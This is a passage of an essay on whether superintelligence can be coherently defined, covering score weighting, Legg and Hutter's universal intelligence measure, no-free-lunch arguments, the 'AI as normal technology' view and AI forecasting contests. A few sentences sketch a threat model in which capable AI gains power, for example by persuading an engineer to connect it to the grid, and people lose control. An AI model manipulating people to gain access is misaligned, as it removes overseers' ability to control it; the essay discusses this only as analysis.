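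Weighting the tests equally does not avoid the problem, because the average also depends on how the testers built the tests. If the mathematics test had stopped at 120 points, P's average would have been 97. If the testers had included six similar negotiation tests instead of one, and P had scored 60 on each, its average over the eight tests would have been 96.

| How the testers combine the scores | Person | System P |
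|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 100 | 157 |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | 100 | 94 |
| Equal weights, mathematics capped at 120 | 100 | 97 |
| Equal weights, six negotiation tests | 100 | 96 |
| Lowest score only | 100 | 60 |

AI developers face these choices whenever they rank models on a benchmark, a standard collection of tests. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), many prominent benchmarks use the plain average by default, although critics object that a gain on one task may not be comparable with a gain on another. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) observes that designers who use weights typically choose them arbitrarily. It proposes a method that gives less weight to similar tests, which would stop anyone from changing the ranking by adding five more negotiation tests. The method deals with duplicates, but it doesn't show that negotiation matters as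 much as mathematics.

Another option is to ignore the scores and combine only the rankings, for example by majority vote. Suppose the mathematics test ranks three systems A, B, C, the forecasting test ranks them B, C, A, and the negotiation test ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three tests put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting gives no consistent order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The choice of method matters less when the tests disagree less. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies Arrow's theorem to AI, with measures of performance as the voters and models as the candidates. It sets out conditions under which a sensible combined ranking is possible, and a way to check whether a real benchmark meets them.

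System P is a good argument against the linear model but a weaker one against Bostrom's definition, which doesn't average abilities. P is worse than a person in one domain out of three, so it isn't a superintelligence under any weighting. If P were ahead in all three, no weighting could put the person ahead. The only remaining difficulty is the word "virtually", because someone has to decide how many failures to allow and how serious they may be.

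### Giving up generality as a goal

Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, want to stop aiming at general intelligence. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that people are not general, and feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Evolution made humans very good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about and recognising objects, and these abilities are hard to give to computers. Chess didn't matter for survival, so Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

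Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that the brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Both sides could be right, because Hassabis and Musk's claim is about a brain without those limits. The definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on which side is right. If people are specialists with a limited range, a machine has less to surpass.

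Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a useful definition of AGI must describe something feasible, be consistent, and let researchers measure progress. They find that definitions covering every computable task describe something infeasible. Definitions based on what humans can do are inconsistent, because they call a limited range of abilities "general". Definitions based on performance are hard to assess, because the list of tasks never ends. The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general", which Bostrom's definition doesn't contain. Goldfeder and colleagues foresee the complaint that this is semantics, and reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of an entire field.

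Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system with it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Researchers would measure it by how fast the system learns. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to achieve it, and their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, greatly outdid earlier methods by concentrating on that one problem. Training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. They allow an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself. This is a large exception, since a hospital can likewise treat almost every illness without being worse at heart surgery, because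 it employs heart surgeons.

The proposal is also closer to superintelligence than its wording suggests. An agent that could learn to beat people at any human task might not be able to keep every skill at once, but many copies of it, each trained for a different job, could together beat people at everything. Measuring speed doesn't remove the need for weights either. If one system learns mathematics in a day and negotiation in a year, while another takes a month to learn each, ranking them still requires deciding which task matters more. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to determine a task's usefulness.

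### Legg and Hutter's single number

The best formal attempt to put every agent on one scale is Legg and Hutter's weighted sum, which they set out in full in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It works like the average for system P, but it covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and the weights come from a mathematical rule:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ in E

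As before, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score of agent π, and V(π, μ) is its expected performance in environment μ. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and performance is the total reward the agent can expect to collect. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which that total can never exceed 1. **E** is the set of all such environments that are computable. **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it when run on some particular computer, which they call the reference machine.

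In one of their simplest environments, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. Agents that learn in this way score higher on the measure, which covers every computable game.

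The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

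The measure puts some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that remembers which actions have led to reward scores higher, and a version with a longer memory scores higher again. AIXI, a hypothetical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, treats the simpler ones as more likely, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI shows that a maximally intelligent agent is not a contradiction, at least on this definition of intelligence. Nobody could build it, though, because no program can compute K for every environment.

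For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, works on a practical version and calls the original only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter had already argued that this limitation does not count against a definition. Mathematicians, for instance, have a good definition of a random sequence, although no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random.

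A more serious problem is that Υ does not measure what Bostrom's definition describes. Nearly all the weight lies on simple games that nobody cares about. Chess already has a small weight, and a peace negotiation or a hospital ward would have far less, since describing either would presumably take a much longer program. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, because much of the brain deals specifically with information from the human senses. A machine could therefore score far above people on Υ and still be far worse than them at surgery.

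### The choice of reference machine

The formula's weights are calculated mathematically, but they depend on which reference machine someone chooses, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

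*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. It describes an environment where the first action AIXI would take leads to no reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Suppose the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all the others. AIXI, the most intelligent agent on the original scale, then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that begins with any other action scores at least 0.999.

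A similar trick can raise any computable agent, even one that does nothing, almost to the top of the scale. It can also make AIXI itself perform badly. An AIXI built around a badly chosen machine might start with a strong belief that departing from some fixed routine leads to permanently low reward. It would then follow the routine as long as the rewards were reasonably high, and so would never learn that the belief was false. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

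Legg and Hutter had hoped that a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity would offer some protection. Moving from one machine to another lengthens programs by at most a fixed number of bits, because the new machine can run a translator for the old one. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but in Υ each extra bit halves an environment's weight. About ten extra bits would reduce a weight to a thousandth, as the rigged machine does to ordinary environments, and a change of that size can reverse the ranking of agents.

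The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but "natural" is hard to define. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to find machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, weighting each machine by how easily the rest imitate it, but no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translator to and from a standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard machine. Bill Hibbard had also pointed out, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that a suitable machine makes any agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment the designer chooses. Later work has not removed the problem. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one of a family with a member for every set of non-negative weights, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*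 (2025) repeats that a bad choice of machine can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

These results support Chilson and Schwitzgebel by giving their Model Y a mathematical counterpart, but they don't show that any two reasonable machines would differ much. It would be strange to give 99.9% of the weight to an environment that punishes one particular opening move forever. Leike and Hutter establish that computation alone does not supply the weights, and that somebody has to judge which environments deserve them.

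They also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one's choice and punishes the other's. Anyone who claims that one mind outperforms another in every case must therefore leave some environments out, as Bostrom does by limiting the comparison to domains of interest.

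### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Some critics think that a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, rules out general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet cited it in 2017 when he argued that there is no such thing, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions that cover every computable task. The theorem has several versions. One that David Wolpert published in 1996 concerns programs that learn from examples to sort things into two classes. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every such program is right 50% of the time on examples it hasn't seen, the same as random guessing.

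Suppose, for example, that a forager has tried three mushrooms and all three were poisonous. The theorem gives every possible sequence the same weight, so the fourth is as likely to be safe as poisonous, and any rule for guessing is right in one case and wrong in the other. More experience doesn't help. Under this assumption, even after a thousand poisonous mushrooms, the next is still as likely to be safe as not.

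The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, which is a very odd assumption about the world. Tor Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. On the theorem's assumption, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, and the theorem would count as much against ants and people as against a superintelligence.

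Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that under this assumption almost all data would be patternless noise. Of all the strings of ones and zeros of a given length, at most about one in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Much real data, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal. To find out whether data from different subjects share the same kind of simplicity, they took neural networks designed for recognising pictures and trained them on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks learned to make good predictions even though the tables have none of the spatial structure of a photograph. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, was strongly biased towards producing sequences with short descriptions, and that even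 untrained networks had this bias. They think this is why one type of network has replaced many specialised programs.

Their evidence shows that one learner can do well in many domains, which the no-free-lunch theorem seemed to forbid. It doesn't show that a generalist will beat the best specialist in each domain. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this for a separate reason. They argue that a fixed supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for any of them. That is correct, but people care about a finite number of tasks, and when tasks share a structure, some of the effort spent on one also helps with the others.

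Intelligence realists can reply that the environments that matter are far from arbitrary, and that some minds cope with more of them than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and illustrates it with ways of predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is perfect for a coin with that bias but bad for most others. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it expects another head with probability 5/6. It soon predicts the 73% coin nearly as well as the fixed rule does, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails,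 Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a probability of one third every time, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss.

Yudkowsky thinks that humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense. Evolution never prepared people to walk on the Moon, yet they have done it, because the Moon is similar enough to the Earth that learning from experience works there. A human would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but no AI will have to operate in one.

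This is a convincing answer to the no-free-lunch argument, and Legg and Hutter give the same answer when they point out that their measure doesn't weight environments equally. It helps less with system P. Mathematics, forecasting and negotiation all belong to the orderly world that people live in, but that is no reason to give mathematics a third of the weight rather than a tenth. Yudkowsky claims only an informal ordering that becomes visible at "large enough milestones", such as the step from an octopus to a human. Oldenburg and colleagues likewise note that a realist need not rank every system in a single line, since different systems may be the best possible under different limits on time or memory. A realist who claims only a partial ordering can accept that there is no answer to whether P is more intelligent than a person and still hold that a person is more intelligent than an octopus.

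## The view that power matters and intelligence does not

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share the pluralists' doubts about ranking minds, but they think the argument about scales is mostly irrelevant. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Such a technology may transform society, but it takes decades and remains a tool. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and prefer to discuss power.

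### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular picture that ranks species on a spectrum of intelligence and puts AI far beyond humans. They share Kelly's objection that intelligence is not well defined across species and can't be measured on a single scale. They consider a second objection more important, which is that power, rather than intelligence, determines how AI will affect the world. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment.

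They support this with human history. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. In a sense, they write, modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

They therefore split intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it is in a position to change. A program that could run a national electricity grid perfectly has no power over the grid until someone connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think the danger comes in two steps. First, capable systems acquire power, and then people lose control of them. Writers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right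 aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would use audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to prevent the first step.

This is a version of the uselessness charge. If people can describe both steps without the word "superintelligence", perhaps they should. But power is no easier to measure on a single scale than intelligence is. The bacteria that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen changed the planet more than any engineer has, but nobody would call them more powerful than people in every important sense.

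The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people developed technology by using their intelligence. Because the human brain didn't change over the last ten thousand years, it can't explain why human power grew in that time, but it might explain why people could start the process and chimpanzees could not. The post also responds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, saying that they hire clever people.

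Capability can also lead to power. A program not connected to the grid might persuade an engineer to connect it. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan therefore works best if AI never becomes much better than people at tasks like persuasion, and they argue that it won't.

### People who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They argue that human intelligence "cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum of intelligence" because people use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. On this view, AI should be compared with people who can use it.

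*AI is not normal technology* objects that this is "approximately true by construction", because people who are allowed to use a machine can always submit its answers as their own. The same would be true of a machine a million times more capable than any human, if it answered questions, so the comparison can't show whether a superintelligence exists.

A better question is how much the person adds to what the AI can do alone. If a person with AI does better than the AI alone, the person still contributes something. If the two do equally well, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is true but trivial. The pair can even do worse, when the person overrules good advice. Their claim is interesting only if people keep adding something in most kinds of work, and they concede that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

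### Chess and chance

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading guide to other tasks because it exposes a particular human weakness, slow calculation. Few jobs outside games require long chains of rapid calculation. When one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world tasks.

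*AI is not normal technology* offers protein structure as a counterexample. Human efforts to predict it had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. The post also cites mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. Two examples don't refute a claim about "relatively few" tasks, but they make speed a doubtful explanation, since mathematicians had decades to work on the conjecture. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the model did centuries of searching in a short time. In that case, speed matters in every field where people search for ideas, and chess is less of a special case.

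Their other reason is irreducible error, the part of a task's difficulty that comes from chance and that no skill removes. Forecasting shows how it works. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

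(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Skill can remove the error in a forecaster's probability estimate, but not the uncertainty of the event itself. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.21, and one who says 60% has 0.22. Even the most capable machine could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already close to this limit in many areas.

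The difficulty is that p, the probability of an event, depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may be 70% likely to go one way given the published polls, and 90% likely given the campaigns' private polls as well. The irreducible part is 0.21 for a forecaster who has seen only the published polls and 0.09 for one who has seen both. People may be near the limit for the evidence they can gather and digest, but a machine that digests more has a different limit. *AI is not normal technology* similarly questions whether people can tell how random the world is from their own level of understanding.

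Unlike the argument about spectrums, this is an argument for impossibility, and it depends on the assumption that someone can compare how well people and machines forecast.

### The wording of the two predictions

To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor turn the argument into predictions. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams or have "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". They insist on the self-interest condition because subjects in persuasion tests often have little to lose. In one study they discuss, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which plenty of people do willingly.

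They admit that the predictions need more precision. It isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience or poor calibration. (Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) They give no number for what counts as winning "meaningfully", and a bot that won only because it was better calibrated might or might not qualify.

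Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction is also bolder than their general claim about people with AI. A simple automated tool might be a program that averages opinion polls, but presumably not the latest language model. If a bot clearly beat a team of trained people, the prediction would be wrong, but they could still maintain that the same people would do equally well with the bot's help.

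### The forecasting contests

The best test so far comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. It has repeatedly matched ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, against the ten best "bots", programs that search for news and use language models to estimate probabilities. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the contest that ran from January to April, in which both teams forecast the same 99 scored questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus picked the bot team by results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky guesses on these 99.

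On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b ÷ h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score about −18.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
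| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In mid-2025 the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one per cent. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big 93.5% of the time. The 93.5% figure implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better. Four professionals still finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring.

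AI systems had a stronger result in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August a bot was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with Preseen. AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). But Wilson's comparison of teams is better evidence, because each Cup has only about fifty questions and the winner of a large field is usually lucky as well as good.

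A third source is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the human group. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, from the human forecasting company Good Judgment, points out that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by looking up data. The company also suspects that the best systems may just be repackaging prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, it adds that the Metaculus professionals are not its Superforecasters,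 and that the leading AI companies have not accepted its invitation to a proper contest.

None of these contests tests exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The Metaculus questions cover Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol as well as elections. In spring the bots beat the professionals by an average of 3.47 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Questions about elections and wars are mostly yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so the bots may be weaker at geopolitics than they are overall, although the samples are small.

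*AI is not normal technology* claims that events are already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not outperform trained people at forecasting. That goes too far, because AI has only matched them. But the post cited a projection that AI would do so by the middle of 2027, and it did so about a year earlier, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting where AI's forecasting ability will stop improving.

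### A limit or a crossing point

Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts a tie, but a tie would also occur at the moment a steadily improving machine passed its human rivals. The Metaculus scores are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and then one more point, a change Wilson finds too small to distinguish from chance. Scores that compare bots with people also can't show how far both are from the best possible forecast.

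There is some sign that neither team had extracted everything from the evidence. The confidence interval for spring implies that scores on single questions typically varied by about 18 points, as they would if one team said 50% and the other 60%. Two teams that had each done so with the same evidence should agree more closely than that.

On ForecastBench, however, market prices have proved very hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done better than the market price they were shown. Allowing for the number of tests, none had. The two that came closest were the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. This could mean that prices are near the limit of what anyone can know, but a price combines the opinions of many traders, so matching it isn't the same as matching one person.

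Daniel Reeves makes a serious case for a limit near human level. In 2010 he and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box-office takings. Perhaps the models had already captured most of what anyone could predict. Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, answers that sport is a special case. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even, because nobody would watch a game with a certain winner. On the football questions, the best forecasts improved on always guessing 50% by a Brier score of 0.04. On Metaculus the improvement is 0.13, so the professionals there have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the football results suggest is possible.

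Alexander then roughly estimates the limit on a scale that puts the language model GPT-4 at 0, professional forecasters at about 35 and a perfect score at 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as the markets improved on the simple models, it would stop at 56. If the improvement is as large as the gap between ordinary superforecasters and Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, it would stop at 65. Chess programs can now give a champion a head start of about 2.4 pawns, and if human forecasters are as far from perfect as human chess players are, the limit would be around 85. Alexander admits that these figures rest on very loose arithmetic, some of it done by AI, and puts the chance that AI goes well beyond human level at about 70%.

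Even the highest limit sounds modest in practice. Suppose a prediction market run by excellent forecasters stands at 50% for an event that will happen. Alexander estimates that the three imagined forecasters would say 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Someone could reasonably deny that 54% "greatly exceeds" 50%. But small advantages add up over many forecasts. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence, since a bot can look for badly priced bets in hundreds of markets every week. So whether a machine far exceeds people at forecasting may depend on whether we judge it by one forecast or a year's results, and Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which.

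Alexander considers forecasting an excellent test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He thinks that if AI levels off near the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, but that if it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. Reeves, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), thinks that Alexander trusts the trend too much and that a plateau would support Narayanan and Kapoor less than he suggests. Reeves seems right about the plateau, because chance limits how well anyone can predict an election but doesn't limit the search for a mathematical proof. If no forecaster could do much better than the best people, forecasting might be one of the few exceptions that "virtually all domains" allows.

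### When the person adds nothing

The contests provide little evidence about people who work with AI. The Metaculus professionals could not see the bots' forecasts, but they may well have consulted chatbots during their three days. If they did, the bots tied with people who already had some AI help. A direct test would add a third team of professionals who see the bots' forecasts before making their own.

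Such a team would probably do well for now. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining human forecasters with AI, and arithmetic supports this as long as the two are about equally good and disagree. Suppose that on two questions a person assigns probabilities of 80% and 50% to the actual outcomes, and a bot assigns 50% and 80%. Their scores are equal, but averaging their forecasts gives 65% both times, which would beat each of them by nearly 3 points per question on the Metaculus scale.

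A team loses its advantage if one partner falls far enough behind. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued for years that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to *AI is not normal technology*, the human partner stopped being useful in about 2013. The same could happen in forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. He is less sure about conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the risk of a stock-market crash, so people may remain useful there for longer.

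Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their general view. They restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) and are expanding it into a book. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He ends the lecture with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence", a surprising word from a critic of the concept, which suggests that he objects to superintelligence as a property of machines alone.

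In a note on Substack, Narayanan argues that AI can take over anything that someone understands well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. This improves on the original argument because it can be tested by checking whether an organisation does worse when people stop doing the interstitial work. It also explains how people might add nothing to any single task and still add something to the whole job. But the argument gives no reason why machines could never learn the interstitial work. Narayanan also describes AI building better AI fully automatically as the point at which people could lose their share of control.

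If machines did learn that work, people with AI and AI alone would perform equally well at everything, but they could still differ in power. Suppose a hospital director approves every treatment that a machine recommends and has never improved on one. She contributes nothing to the medicine, but she can switch the machine off. Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, so the machine could be a superintelligence while she remained in charge of it.

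## The view that superintelligence needs no single scale

Many people who take superintelligence seriously agree with the critics that intelligence is not one quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn of human extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A companion web page is titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, and their answer is "No". They accept that more computing power won't always produce a smarter machine, that a smarter machine won't always be more powerful, and that progress can stall. But they think none of this is a reason to expect AI to stop near the human level. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

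Yudkowsky and Soares also think they can do without a precise definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they use "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but don't yet understand, much as people made fire before they knew any chemistry. They apply the label to what a system can do, not to the process inside it. A machine that did world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have enormous effects, even if philosophers decided it was not truly intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the word must name a hidden essence, but a weaker one to the charge of vagueness, because nobody can yet point to a superintelligence the way people could point to a fire.

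*Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) offers rough criteria. AI is "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individual people, though the best humans may still win at a few tasks. It is "superintelligent" if neither individuals nor groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. Judging whether a system is better "overall" again requires weighting its strengths and weaknesses, and people can disagree about which weights are fair. The criterion for superintelligence avoids that problem because people would have no important strengths left to weigh against the machine's.

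### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task compared and better at some. System P, which beats or loses to a typical person depending on the weights, does not dominate anyone. Suppose that System Q has P's scores in mathematics and forecasting but scores 105 in negotiation. If the three weights are a, b and c, and they add up to 1, Q's lead over the person is:

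200a + 10b + 5c

No choice of weights can make this negative. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 put P behind, but Q still scores 125.5. System R, which scores 95 in negotiation, is a borderline case.

| | Mathematics | Forecasting | Negotiation | Lead over the person, from least to most favourable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| System P | 300 | 110 | 60 | −40 to 200 |
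| System R | 300 | 110 | 95 | −5 to 200 |
| System Q | 300 | 110 | 105 | 5 to 200 |

Dominance also doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of mathematics are worth a point of negotiation. It depends only on the order of the scores within each domain, so Q would still dominate if testers marked the negotiation test on a different scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival formulas, Model X and Model Y, would both rank Q above those it dominates, as long as better performance raised the score in both.

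People already compare abilities without a single scale. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Alexander gives the example that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. This is shorthand for many true statements about lifting weights, wrestling and grip. There may be no objective answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at different things. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

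Alexander adds that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, "strength" would be a worthless concept. That would be a reason to call the word useless, but not incoherent. One person could still have both stronger arms and a stronger grip than another. Such cases would be rarer, and people would have less need for a word that covers them.

### How far dominance rescues the definition

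Dominance shows that Q exceeds a person, but Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to exceed people *greatly*. Whether Q's overall lead is large still depends on the weights, which could make it 5 points or 200. A defender can avoid this problem by requiring a large lead in each domain, which is also the more natural reading of Bostrom's words. Q would then not qualify as a superintelligence, because it is far ahead only in mathematics.

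Without a single scale, each domain needs its own standard for what counts as a big gap. A five-point difference in negotiation scores might separate two ordinary diplomats, or an ordinary diplomat from the best who ever lived. Dominance can't supply the standard, because a sprinter who is always 1% faster than everyone else wins every race without being much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion has this problem, since it suggests that a gap is big enough when people can no longer compete. Measures such as the hours a task takes are a better guide to the size of a gap than the number of wins.

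The result also depends on how someone divides the domains. Adding five more copies of the negotiation test would not affect Q's dominance, but splitting the test could. Suppose it combined haggling over prices, where Q scores 140, with calming people in a crisis, where Q scores 70. Q's average is 105, but listing the skills separately shows that Q is worse than a person at calming people. The single negotiation score hid the choice to weight the two skills equally. Finer divisions create more chances to lose, and the extreme case is Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent dominates another across all computable environments.

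A big lead gives some protection against this. The best chess programs beat people in openings and endgames, and in fast games and slow ones, so it hardly matters how anyone divides up chess. Bostrom's "virtually" also helps, and System R suggests how to make it more exact. R doesn't dominate a person, but it falls behind only under lopsided weights. R is always ahead if each domain gets at least 3% of the weight, whereas P is always ahead only if each domain gets at least about 14%. A defender could therefore say that a system is ahead in virtually all domains if it stays ahead under every weighting anyone could seriously propose. That would leave much less to argue about, though people would still disagree about which weightings are serious.

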